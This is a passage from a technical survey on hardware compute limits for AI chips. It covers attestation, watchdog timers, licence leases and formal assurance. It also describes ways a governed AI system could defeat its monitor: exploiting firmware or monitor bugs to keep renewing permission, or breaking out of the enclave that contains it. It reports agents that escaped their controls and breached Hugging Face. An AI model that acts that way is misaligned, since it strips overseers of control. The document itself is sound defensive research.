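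These overheads are significant by Petrie and Aarne's standard. They guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from the top. If a loss of computing power counts as an equal increase in cost, developers would probably encrypt NVLink traffic only if regulations required it, and would need a stronger push than that to encrypt memory. Authenticating only a random sample of the data would take less computing power. Every message would carry what looks like a proof of authenticity, but only some of the proofs would be real, and an attacker couldn't tell which. This would help detect altered messages, but it wouldn't keep the data secret.

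### On the chip, in the network card or in a spare slot

Designers can put a guarantee processor in several places, and the most secure of them takes the longest to deploy.

| Placement | Security | Access to data | Time to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the AI chip | Strongest, because an attacker would have to alter signals inside the chip | Direct access to the chip's state | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
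| In the network card | Intermediate: it sits on a main data path, but it is a separate part that somebody could remove | Traffic between servers or racks, and possibly the chip's memory | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward |
| In a plug-in card | Weakest, because the chip can work without it and an attacker can more easily fake its readings | Possibly the chip's memory, and power use in some versions | No separate estimate, but probably no longer than the network card |

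For on-chip placement, Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to add the processor to all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips without it to become useless for frontier AI work. The retrofit estimate covers only the time until deployment could happen, not the time it would take to reach every existing chip, so the real difference may be smaller than the table shows.

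Putting the monitor on the chip might be quicker if manufacturers repurposed processors already there. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small control processors on each of its AI chips, and the ones that manage the chip have full access to its memory. A firmware update could in principle turn some of them into a guarantee processor. Only Nvidia could provide the update, and outsiders would find the result harder to inspect than a purpose-built open design. The designers would also have to make sure the monitor shared no cache with the workload, or the leakage problem would return.

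O'Gara and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of a chip's state a secure processor must read to classify a workload with confidence. If network traffic and power readings are enough to do this, a regulator gains little by waiting years for an on-chip monitor.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising option for developers outside the chip companies. Modern network cards already have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and Amazon has replaced the standard cards in Nvidia's 72-chip racks with its own. Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million project to build an interlock into such a card.

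However, only part of the traffic passes through a network card. The 72 chips in one of these racks communicate over NVLink, which bypasses the card, so an interlock there does not cover every path into the chip. This may not matter much yet for a limit of 10²⁶ operations. At the H100's peak rate, 72 chips would need about 22 years to reach the limit, so a developer who wanted to reach it sooner would have to connect several racks through cards that the monitor can observe. That time gets shorter with each faster generation of chips. The gap is more serious for lower limits, and for rules about what kind of training is allowed, because a developer could break those inside a single rack.

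A plug-in card would disrupt a data centre least. It could go in a storage drive slot, which operators may leave empty, or replace the module that manages each server. But the card would have most of Copilot's limitations, since it would read memory from outside without controlling what enters the chip. It would also need Nvidia's cooperation to read that memory while confidential computing is on. The card could still provide useful evidence against a company that fears getting caught. On its own, it would be a poor way to throttle the chip, because the chip can run without it.

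In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but by their own estimates only the fastest retrofit could have met that date. A government that wants a throttle soon would have to accept one of the weaker positions, and other governments might not trust it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that merely thinking somebody has probably subverted the monitoring could be enough to undermine an agreement between states. As a last resort, the states could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, but they would also lose the income from running existing AI models.

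## Remote attestation: proving which monitor is running

A regulator may approve a monitor's code, but the operator of the data centre where the monitor runs could load an altered version. Remote attestation addresses this with a signed statement from the hardware about which software a machine has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out a common vocabulary for the technique. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The IETF classes the document as informational, and it describes how the parts of an attestation system fit together without prescribing a protocol.

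### One attestation, step by step

In RFC 9334, the machine being checked is the Attester, and it supplies Evidence about itself. The Verifier assesses the Evidence and issues an Attestation Result, which the Relying Party uses to make a decision, such as whether to grant access. The Verifier needs an Endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch for the hardware, and a Reference Value Provider to supply the approved measurements.

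For a throttle, the Attester would be the device that runs the monitor, and the Relying Party would be whatever grants compute, such as a server that signs licences. The regulator might run the Verifier, which checks the monitor's software, while the monitor checks the governed system's behaviour.

A simple attestation has five steps:

1. The Verifier sends the Attester a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
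2. The Attester's hardware measures the loaded software by computing its hash.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the nonce together, using a private key that ordinary software can't read.
4. The Verifier checks the signature. It then follows a chain of certificates, each vouching for the next key, to a manufacturer it trusts.
5. The Verifier compares the hash with the approved value and issues the Attestation Result.

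The nonce prevents a compromised machine from replaying an accurate response it sent last month, because the old signature would cover a different nonce. However, it proves only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may take its measurements at start-up and store them until someone requests them, so a fresh signature can cover an old measurement.

Most machines load software in layers, and each layer measures the next before starting it. In one of the RFC's examples, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), and the bootloader then measures the kernel. The bootloader must not be able to alter its own measurement. The code in read-only memory is the root of trust. Nothing measures it, so the Verifier has to rely on the Endorser to vouch for it.

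The result can reach the Relying Party in two ways. In the "passport" model, the Attester collects the result from the Verifier and presents it to the Relying Party. In the "background-check" model, the Relying Party receives the Evidence and sends it to the Verifier to check. A throttle that uses passports could keep compliant chips working through a short Verifier outage, but a passport might remain valid after the machine's software had changed. Background checks can use newer Evidence, but every decision depends on reaching the Verifier.

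Anyone who obtains the signing key can forge the Evidence. Foreshadow extracted such keys from Intel processors using only software, and a later attack, TEE.fail, extracted them with physical access.

### AI chips depend on the processor beside them

Nvidia publishes few details of how its AI chips attest themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process for the H100 from patents, presentations, open-source drivers and experiments. Each chip leaves the factory with a unique identity key fixed in its hardware. At start-up, the chip loads its firmware, measures certain hardware security settings and uses the measurements to derive a second key for signing attestation reports. The identity key signs a certificate for this second key.

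The Verifier receives a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's own. It replaces the last one with a copy it already holds, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one, and checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then requests the report, which contains 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration. Nvidia supplies the approved values for each version of the driver and firmware, and the chip fails the check if any record doesn't match.

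The chip refuses to load firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, but an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Attestation lets a Verifier reject that firmware by its version. The attestation report covers the chip's firmware and settings, but not the job the chip is running. A throttle's designers would have to include the operation counter's firmware among the measured components, and the count itself would need a separate signed message.

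The Verifier that Gu and colleagues describe runs in a confidential virtual machine on the ordinary processor beside the AI chip. Nvidia's confidential mode requires such a virtual machine. An attacker who controlled it could make the Verifier report that the chip had passed, regardless of the evidence, so a remote regulator needs proof about the processor too. Intel (2026) therefore recommends attesting both together. Its service checks the processor's evidence, forwards the AI chip's evidence to Nvidia's service, and issues one signed result for both.

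This arrangement makes the regulator dependent on two companies' services. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result, and a throttle that treats a missing result as a failure would restrict compliant chips. Intel offers a local alternative to part of Nvidia's service, but that alternative still gets the approved values and certificate status from Nvidia. Each request can cover at most eight AI chips, so one round of checks on a cluster of 100,000 would take at least 12,500 requests.

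A regulator could handle fewer messages by using what the RFC calls a lead Attester, which collects Evidence from other devices and passes it on. The regulator would still need its own list of the chips that should be there. Otherwise it might not notice that a chip had sent no Evidence, and that chip could be running anything.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia are drafting a common format for combined attestation results in Microsoft's cloud (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). Under the draft, the Relying Party should release secrets only if every component passes. A result reflects only the machine's state when the machine collected the evidence, so the draft assumes that the hardware stays the same after set-up. If somebody adds a chip later, the machine needs a complete new attestation.

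Kostal and colleagues also assume that AI chips do not share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink. That would seriously restrict large training runs, which are the main target of a compute limit.

### The gap between check and use

Software can change immediately after a successful attestation, a problem security researchers call "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). Birkholz and colleagues accept that this is always possible and say the aim is only to make the evidence recent enough for whoever relies on it. Like Copilot, ordinary attestation can miss a change that somebody reverses before the next check.

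De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, calculated what it would cost to close the gap by measuring constantly. They considered a small microcontroller, the kind of cheap processor found in sensors. Measuring 4 kilobytes of its program memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second. Suppose the fastest harmful change, including its removal, takes a million cycles. To be certain of catching it, the device must leave less than a million cycles between measurements, so the share of its time available for useful work is less than

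1 million ÷ (1 million + 3.6 million) ≈ 22%.

The processor would spend almost 80% of its time measuring itself. Measuring at random intervals doesn't solve this, because the longest possible gap between measurements must still be shorter than the fastest harmful change.

Their remedy, RATA, uses a small hardware circuit that detects any write to program memory and stores the time of the latest one where software can't alter it. The signed report includes this time. Suppose the regulator approved the software on Monday, and somebody changed it on Wednesday and restored it on Thursday. A report on Friday would contain the approved code but show a modification on Thursday, so the regulator would know that the software had been changed since its approval.

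A second version of RATA needs no clock. After a change, the hardware stores the nonce from the next authenticated request, and the Verifier looks up when it sent that nonce. The same idea could help a monitor in an enclave that lacks a trustworthy clock.

The version with a clock adds 1.4% to the microcontroller's logic and registers. The version without one adds 3.8% to the logic and 4.8% to the registers. Neither slows the attestation. If nothing has changed since the last full check, the device can attest to the 32-byte modification record alone, which is about ten times faster than measuring 4 kilobytes again. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon also used automated tools to prove that the circuits follow their specification.

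RATA detects changes but does not prevent them, and it does not protect against hardware tampering. The researchers built it for simple devices with one processor core and about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory. An AI chip loads new programs for every job, so a regulator would learn very little from a record of the latest change to all its code. The idea would fit a guarantee processor better, since its software should change only when somebody installs an approved update.

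A related weakness affected DICE, a set of industry specifications for attesting small devices. A DICE device derives its attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware at start-up, so altered firmware should produce a different key, which the Verifier would reject. The design assumes that this key is also evidence of what the device runs later. Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber (2022) showed in *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* that this assumption can fail.

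Their attack worked remotely, but it required a copy of the firmware and an exploitable memory bug in it. They demonstrated it with a bug they had added themselves. They proposed updating firmware to remove such bugs, having devices check signatures before starting any firmware, and deriving the key from additional inputs. A throttle's designers can also keep the key away from the monitor's ordinary software, as in the system RATA builds on, where only a small, unchangeable attestation program can use the key.

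### Checking the path a program took

An attacker may be able to exploit a bug to make a program's instructions run in the wrong order without changing its code. Suppose a monitor reads the operation count, compares it with the limit, and then either renews the chip's permission or stops the chip. If an attacker made the monitor skip the comparison and renew the chip's permission, the code and its hash would stay the same.

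Control-flow attestation is meant to catch this. The device records each jump from one part of the program to another, and the Verifier checks whether the program's design allows the resulting path. *ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) describes two common ways to report the path, each with a drawback.

The device can combine the whole path into a single hash, which takes up little space. But to check the hash, the Verifier needs a record of every valid path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2³⁰ possible paths, more than a billion. A wrong hash also doesn't show where the program left the valid path.

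Alternatively, the device can send a complete log, which is easier to check but quickly fills a small device's memory. It can shorten the log by replacing common stretches of the path with brief symbols that the Verifier can expand, as *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) explains.

*HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) uses the processor's performance counters instead of logging every jump. The program runs in one enclave and its checker in another. The counters count events such as completed instructions and taken branches, and the checker works out whether any valid path could have produced those totals. The program can't send anything out of its enclave until the check passes, and it stops if the check fails.

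The method never rejects a valid path, but it detects few violations in long or complicated stretches of code, where many different paths can produce the same counts. Adding more points at which the checker reads the counters improves detection but slows the program. The checker also accepts any number of repetitions of a loop, even if the code specifies exactly 16. It therefore couldn't confirm that a monitor had rechecked all 300 operations in a required sample.

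Pott and colleagues tested a prototype on Keystone, an open-source enclave system for RISC-V processors. The prototype could be harder to use in some Intel enclaves because they restrict performance counters.

A program can also take a valid path with the wrong data. If somebody changed the monitor's stored limit from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁷, the monitor would still read the count, compare it and renew permission in the correct order. Detecting this requires evidence about the data. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) describes an extension called data-flow attestation, which includes a program's inputs in the signed report. For a throttle, the report would need to cover at least the limit, the count and the latest decision.

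### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applied attestation to a working AI agent. A developer who claims that an agent's answers pass through a guardrail, a program that checks for harmful or false content, may have altered it or left it out. Users can't inspect the developer's server, and the developer may not want to reveal how the agent works.

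Their solution runs the agent and the guardrail together in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave first loads and measures a public program, which contains the guardrail and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent. The developer then loads the private agent, which the enclave doesn't measure. For each answer, the enclave can sign a document containing

- m, the hash of the public program, and
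- d = Hash(x, r), where x is the user's request and r is the answer.

A user who has the public program can compute m independently and compare. The second hash, d, ties the proof to one exchange, so the developer can't attach the proof to a different answer. A throttle could use the same method to tie a proof to a particular operation count.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and simulated three kinds of tampering. Verification detected all ten changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed document and all 100 changes to the agent's answer. These results suggest that the implementation works, but any correctly built system of hashes and signatures should catch such changes. The tests did not include an agent trying to break out of the program that contained it.

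A proof took about 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to check. Running in the enclave also made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the agent. This is mostly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory, which requires a larger server. The difference is only about $130 a month. But the agent's language model ran elsewhere, so none of these figures covers attestation of the AI chips that a throttle would limit.

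The attested content filter, Llama Guard 3, was much less reliable than the proof that it had run. It found 54% of the unsafe items in the test data (its recall), and 59% of the items it flagged were in fact unsafe (its precision). The usual combined score, F1, is

2 × 0.59 × 0.54 ÷ (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56,

where 1 would be perfect. An answer could therefore come with a valid proof even though the filter had missed something harmful. A fact-checking guardrail did better, with an F1 score of 0.76 on false statements.

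For this reason, Jin and colleagues insist that developers shouldn't advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. They add that a malicious developer can study the public guardrail and look for ways around it. The code for a throttle's monitor may not need to be public if only the regulator has to verify it. The regulator could keep a classifier secret and still hold its approved hash, although other governments would then have to trust the regulator's judgement.

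The proof also depends on the measured program having no flaw that would let the unmeasured agent bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only written instructions for the agent, not executable code. This may be enough against the adversary they consider, a dishonest or careless developer. In a throttle, however, the agent itself is a possible adversary, and it would share an enclave with the program that checks it. An agent that writes and runs its own programs would have many more chances to find and exploit a flaw, so a throttle would need a stronger barrier between the agent and the checking program, such as separate hardware.

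### Acting on the result

When a proof fails in Jin and colleagues' system, the user learns not to trust the answer, but the agent keeps running. Attestation only provides information, so it cannot limit a system on its own. In the RFC's terms, the Verifier reports its findings and the Relying Party decides what the Attester may do. To enforce that decision, the Relying Party must control something the governed system needs, such as a licence or a decryption key.

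Remote attestation is less common in practice than in theory. In *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck reviewed 110 research papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that hardware-based attestation still has limited use in "zero trust" networks, where a device's access depends on evidence that it is in good condition.

A compromised device might also refuse to send any report. Caulfield and colleagues note that designers usually treat silence as a sign of compromise, which is sensible for detection but doesn't show what went wrong or stop the device. Their design, ACFA, records a microcontroller's control flow in memory that software can't alter, then interrupts the program to send the log. The program can continue only after the Verifier receives and accepts the log. If the Verifier finds a problem, it can trigger a repair program that malicious software on the device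 can't block. The device can also be set to halt if an attacker cuts the connection indefinitely.

Other designs for control-flow auditing also keep the program paused until the Verifier replies, according to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026). The time an AI chip lost this way would depend on how often it had to wait. If each reply took a tenth of a second and the chip worked for ten seconds between checks, it would be idle about 1% of the time. That alone would use up much of the 1–2% increase in cost that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would typically tolerate.

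Pausing the chip is a stronger response than holding back a program's output until the check is complete, as Pott and colleagues' design does. Holding back output can't undo the computation behind it, so a compute limit has to make the chip's permission to continue depend on the check's result. Birkholz and colleagues give a simple example, a watchdog timer that resets a device unless it regularly receives fresh Attestation Results about the device's health.

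## Leases and watchdog timers: making the limit hold when the monitor fails

A throttle "fails closed" if the chip stops whenever valid permission stops arriving, so crashing the monitor or blocking its messages doesn't remove the limit. Petrie chose this design for his embedded off-switch because a stop signal may never reach a chip that someone has moved to an unknown place, shielded and kept offline. Guillotine's heartbeats work the same way.

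But an ordinary network fault can also stop the chip, so a designer has to decide how long the chip may run without fresh permission and what happens when that time is up.

### From the watchdog to the grenade

An ordinary watchdog timer doesn't fail closed against a hostile program. Stajano and Anderson (2000), in *The Grenade Timer*, explain that engineers developed these timers for industrial controllers, where electrical noise could corrupt the memory and leave the machine executing nonsense. The timer counts down and resets the processor at zero. Working software keeps reloading the counter, so the reset happens only after a crash, but a malicious program can reload the counter too.

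One example is a prepaid electricity meter that also runs a program from the customer's bank. If the bank's program never releases the processor, through a bug or on purpose, the meter can't cut off the power when the credit runs out. A compute throttle has the same problem if the governed system shares a processor with the code that should stop it.

Stajano and Anderson's solution, the grenade timer, has a counter that not even the operating system can reload while it is running. The operating system sets a limit of, say, 20 million clock cycles, starts the countdown and hands the processor to a guest program. The guest can finish early but can't get more time. When the counter reaches zero, the timer resets the processor and the operating system takes over again. This works only if the guest can't overwrite the operating system, so they also propose circuitry that confines the guest to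 one region of memory.

A grenade timer suits short jobs. A months-long training run would need either a limit of months or constant restarts, unless someone outside the machine could extend the time.

### The authenticated watchdog timer

Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, designed a timer that allows this. They wanted to regain control of devices such as traffic sensors and lift controllers after an attacker had taken over all the ordinary software on them. Their system, CIDER, relies on a remote server called the hub, which holds a private signing key. It works as follows:

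1. After a reset, trusted code runs before anything else. It gives the timer a time limit, such as one day, and the hub's public key. Software can't undo this until the next reset.
2. The device's ordinary software gets a nonce from the timer and sends it to the hub, along with signed evidence of which software the device started.
3. If the evidence is satisfactory, the hub signs a deferral ticket that contains the nonce and a number of seconds.
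4. The timer checks the signature and the nonce, then postpones the reset by that number of seconds.
5. If no valid ticket arrives in time, the timer resets the device. The trusted code runs again and starts the ordinary software only if the hub has approved it. Otherwise, it installs a replacement from the hub.

The ordinary software only carries the messages. It can lose a ticket, but that leads to a reset. It can't forge a ticket without the hub's private key, and it can't reuse an old one because the nonce would be wrong.

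The trusted start-up code never runs at the same time as the software it controls. Before it hands over the processor, it erases its secrets from working memory and sets hardware locks, called latches, that only a reset can release. This avoids much of the difficulty of isolating two programs on one processor, which attacks such as Spectre exposed. The timer has to keep running, so Xu and colleagues put it on a separate microcontroller that costs less than $3. Two data wires and a reset wire connect it to the main board.

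The timer has very little effect on performance. With a new ticket every minute, standard benchmarks ran 0.28%, 0.32% and 0.64% slower on the three boards that Xu and colleagues tested. With a ticket every five minutes, the slowdown was at most 0.16%. Startup slowed more, with the smallest board taking 4.35 seconds instead of 0.01, and about 30 seconds if it had to download a software patch.

*The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) eliminates the extra microcontroller. Its system, Lazarus, runs the timer as software in TrustZone, a protected area of some ARM processors, on a type of chip that costs a few dollars at most. Fetching a ticket every minute used 0.8% of the processor's time, and fetching one a day used 0.001%. The timer contains no secrets, so reading the protected area would not help an attacker postpone the reset. Lazarus also blocks the low-power modes that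 would stop the timer's clock. A throttle would need a similar guarantee that the timer keeps running whenever the AI chip can compute.

### What remains after a complete takeover

Even if an attacker controls the kernel and every ordinary program, the hub can regain control of what the device runs within a bounded time. That time can be longer than one ticket lasts. To speed up restarts, CIDER allows ordinary software to fetch a "boot ticket" in advance, which lets the device start once without contacting the hub. Hostile software that already has a boot ticket can therefore survive one reset. If its deferral ticket has four hours left when the hub stops issuing new ones, and a reset sets the timer to one day, the software can run for another 28 hours.

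This guarantee assumes that the hardware and the trusted code work correctly, the hub is secure, and the attacker has no physical access. Xu and colleagues also assume that nobody can block the network forever, but only the repair depends on this. The reset needs no network connection, so a throttle's limit would hold even if the connection never came back.

Neither system detects a takeover. The hub checks only a hash of the software the device started, so an attacker who exploited a bug without changing that software could keep getting tickets until somebody discovered the attack by other means. In a throttle, each ticket would have to depend on both the hash and the monitor's latest findings about the governed system's behaviour.

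*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) found that neither system provides unconditional recovery as promised. Attackers could make a device unavailable by manipulating the tickets, and a weakness in the trusted firmware could let an attack prevent recovery. For a throttle, the firmware weakness is more serious because the limit depends on that code, whereas a chip that stops for lack of tickets has not exceeded its limit.

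The paper's redesign runs a minimal version of the application while it checks whether a network fault or an attack caused the disruption. This raised availability during a network attack from 1.66% to 99.95%, counting time in the minimal mode as available. A throttle could similarly let a chip run slowly during an outage.

### Forcing a check or a repair

Most roots of trust are passive, meaning they prove something about a device only when asked, so hostile software can defeat them by discarding the request. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) describes an active root of trust, which guarantees that a trusted task will run when a chosen event occurs. The event can be almost anything that interrupts the processor, such as a timer reaching zero, a message arriving or a temperature reading crossing a threshold.

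When the event occurs, the processor switches to the trusted task. A hardware circuit checks that nothing interrupts the task or changes the memory while it runs. Any interference resets the chip, and the trusted task then runs first, before other software can interfere again. In one example, the task sounds an alarm when the temperature gets too high, even if an attacker controls all the other software. In a throttle, the event could be an operation counter reaching its limit, and the task could halt the chip. The guarantee would still depend on an accurate counter, because one that missed operations would trigger the task too late.

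ACFA, the control-flow auditing system by Caulfield and colleagues, uses an active root of trust to force repairs. It interrupts a program to get the verifier's decision when a timer expires, the log is full, the program finishes or the device restarts. The repair routine might install new software, erase the memory or shut the device down. After a repair, the device has to attest to its new state before resuming work.

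Caulfield and colleagues demonstrated this with a password program containing a deliberate memory bug. The verifier found the invalid path in the log and shut the device down. Each exchange took 0.66 to 0.77 seconds, depending on program size.

Designers also have to choose what happens if the verifier never replies. The strict version of ACFA waits indefinitely. A "best-effort" version resumes after a timeout, but an attacker who jams the network would escape the check. Caulfield and colleagues see little reason to guarantee availability to a compromised program. They also mention a middle option, in which the program runs for a fixed period before the device checks again for a reply.

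| Design | What triggers it | What it guarantees | Measured cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | No valid ticket by the deadline | A reset, then software the hub has approved | 0.28–0.64% slower with a ticket every minute | Three boards priced at about $15 to $240 |
| Lazarus | No valid ticket by the deadline | A reset, then software the hub has approved | 0.8% of processor time with a ticket every minute | A 96 MHz microcontroller |
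| GAROTA | A hardware event the designer chooses | A trusted task runs without interference | 2.3% more logic and 4.8% more registers | A microcontroller with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory |
| ACFA | A timer, a full log, or the program finishing or restarting | The verifier gets the log and can force a repair | About 18.7% more hardware | The same type of microcontroller as GAROTA |

All four are for small devices, and some parts would be hard to transfer to an AI server. ACFA, for example, checks physical memory addresses. On larger processors, privileged software maps a program's addresses to physical ones, and an attacker might control that software. Caulfield and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

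A separate timer with a reset wire would probably be easier to transfer to AI chips, since it doesn't need to read the chip's memory. Amazon's Nitro hardware already controls the reset pins of whole servers. But resetting an AI chip would be more disruptive than resetting a traffic sensor, because restarting one chip can interrupt a job that runs on thousands.

### Licences for AI chips

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out a simple version of offline licensing, an idea other researchers had proposed for AI chips. A regulator signs a small file that specifies a chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second.

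When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a stored licence. It accepts one only if the signature is valid, the licence is for that chip, and the licence number is higher than any the chip has used. The firmware then records the number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and lets the chip work. The meter falls with every clock cycle. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until the firmware finds another valid licence.

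Clock cycles measure how long a chip has been running, not how much arithmetic it has done. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to switch whole chips on or off. A limit on cycles can still cap computation, since a chip can perform only so many operations per cycle.

The record of used licences must survive a loss of power, and nobody must be able to restore an older version. One option is fuse memory, whose bits the chip can set but never clear. Petrie warns that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. A chip with 100 spare bits that used one per licence could accept a new licence about every 18 days over a five-year life. Alternatively, the chip can send the regulator a random number whenever it starts, as in the off-switch. This requires no record of old licences, but the chip can't restart without a reply.

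Owners might also stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. A chip's total unused permission then matters more than the size of a single licence. Petrie suggests that regulators require signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware version could be ready for deployment within a year, and a more secure hardware version in two to four years. In April 2026, Ansari cited an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to deploy widely enough.

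FlexHEG could use leases more selectively. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an unexpired licence only for certain computations, such as those above a compute threshold. With such a threshold, an outage would not affect smaller jobs. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the design goals because some rules depend on time.

A lease that expires after a day needs a clock that neither the governed system nor the operator can slow down or set back. An SGX enclave normally lacks one. A cycle counter avoids part of this problem because, if it uses the same clock as the arithmetic circuits, slowing the clock also slows the computation. However, an allowance of cycles has no expiry date. An owner could leave a chip with a stored 90-day allowance in a warehouse for a year and still use all of it. Petrie's off-switch partly prevents this, since its allowance returns to zero whenever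 the chip loses power.

### How long a lease should last

The amount of computation still possible after a regulator refuses renewal is at most

number of chips × operations per second × seconds left on the lease.

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half the H100's peak rate. With a one-day lease, the cluster can perform at most 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations before the lease expires, which is less than 1% of a 10²⁶ limit. With a 90-day lease, it can perform up to 7.8 × 10²⁵, or 78% of the limit.

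Lower thresholds require shorter leases. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk. The 18-day licences in the fuse-memory example would leave this cluster enough time for 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds that threshold. Larger clusters also need shorter leases. To keep the computation possible within one lease below 1% of 10²⁶ operations, leases would be limited to about 28 hours for 10,000 chips and less than three hours for 100,000.

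Longer leases reduce the work lost to outages. If each chip renews its lease to full length when half the time remains, a chip with a one-day lease could work through any outage of up to 12 hours. If a longer outage stopped all 10,000 chips for a day, it would waste 240,000 chip-hours, worth $480,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

More frequent renewals also lead to more mistaken refusals. The table below assumes that each renewal has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly refused.

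| Lease length | Most operations after a refusal | Longest outage without a stoppage | Mistaken refusals a year, for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10²² | 30 minutes | 175 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²³ | 12 hours | 7 |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 days | 1 |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 45 days | Fewer than 0.1 |

The real difference may be smaller, because a monitor that reviews a week's work at once has more chances to make a mistake than one that reviews an hour's. Renewing early also gives people time to correct errors. With a one-day lease, the operator would have 12 hours to appeal before the chip stopped, but a governed system that had broken the rules would also keep running for those 12 hours.

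The messages would not be a serious burden. A ticket request and reply in Lazarus total 288 bytes, so one round for 10,000 chips would take less than 3 megabytes. Delivering them reliably is harder. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that fewer than 1% of network attacks of one common type lasted more than 24 hours. Petrie recommends that licences for the off-switch last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery of storage devices as a backup.

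An expired lease can slow chips down instead of stopping them. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that shut down or run at reduced capacity when a licence expires. At a tenth of its normal speed, the example cluster would take more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Slowing the chips would therefore make a week's outage much less costly to the operator and add little to the total, but they would eventually have to stop for the limit to hold.

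Designers could also combine a lease with a stop signal, which would usually halt the chip within seconds. The lease would limit the damage if somebody blocked the signal. Leases of several days would then be more acceptable, but only if signals are rarely blocked or the system can do little harm in that time. Total operations are a poor measure of that harm, because an AI agent breaking into other computers might do serious damage in a few minutes with a tiny fraction of the cluster's compute.

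### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

AI companies have begun to use a similar default for agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had changed its procedures after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform. An AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

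This rule fails closed when the responders are uncertain, because they need a positive reason to let the agent continue. It doesn't fail closed if the monitor breaks down or misses something, since no alert means no pause. People also have to carry out the pause. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, but an operator has to decide to use it.

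OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In that case, a 30-minute delay would have been short enough, but a one-day lease might have left little margin. A lease that the monitor had to keep renewing would help if the monitor stopped working, but not if it wrongly approved the agent's behaviour. Frequent renewals might not fix this: Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials.

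## Software flaws in the trusted components and the use of formal proof

A lease stops the chip when the monitor stops renewing it, but it doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the monitor and keeps renewing the lease. A governed system might do this by exploiting a bug in the monitor, or in the kernel or firmware beneath it. Software flaws are a more immediate route for the system than physical attacks, because it already runs code on the machine but would need a human accomplice to open an enclosure or tap the wires to the memory. A software attack is also easier to repeat, because a firmware bug is present in every device that runs the same version, while hardware has to be modified chip by chip.

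### Patched flaws in enclaves and kernels

AMD's SEV-SNP protects a confidential virtual machine only if the processor runs genuine AMD microcode. Code in the processor's read-only memory therefore checks the signature on each microcode update. SecurityWeek reported that in February 2025 AMD released patches for CVE-2024-56161, a flaw Google had found in this check. According to AMD, an attacker with administrator privileges on the machine could use the flaw to load malicious microcode, which would put the secrecy and integrity of a confidential virtual machine at risk.

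A cluster's operator normally has those privileges. A governed system would have to acquire them first, but it could then attack a monitor that was supposed to be safe even from administrators.

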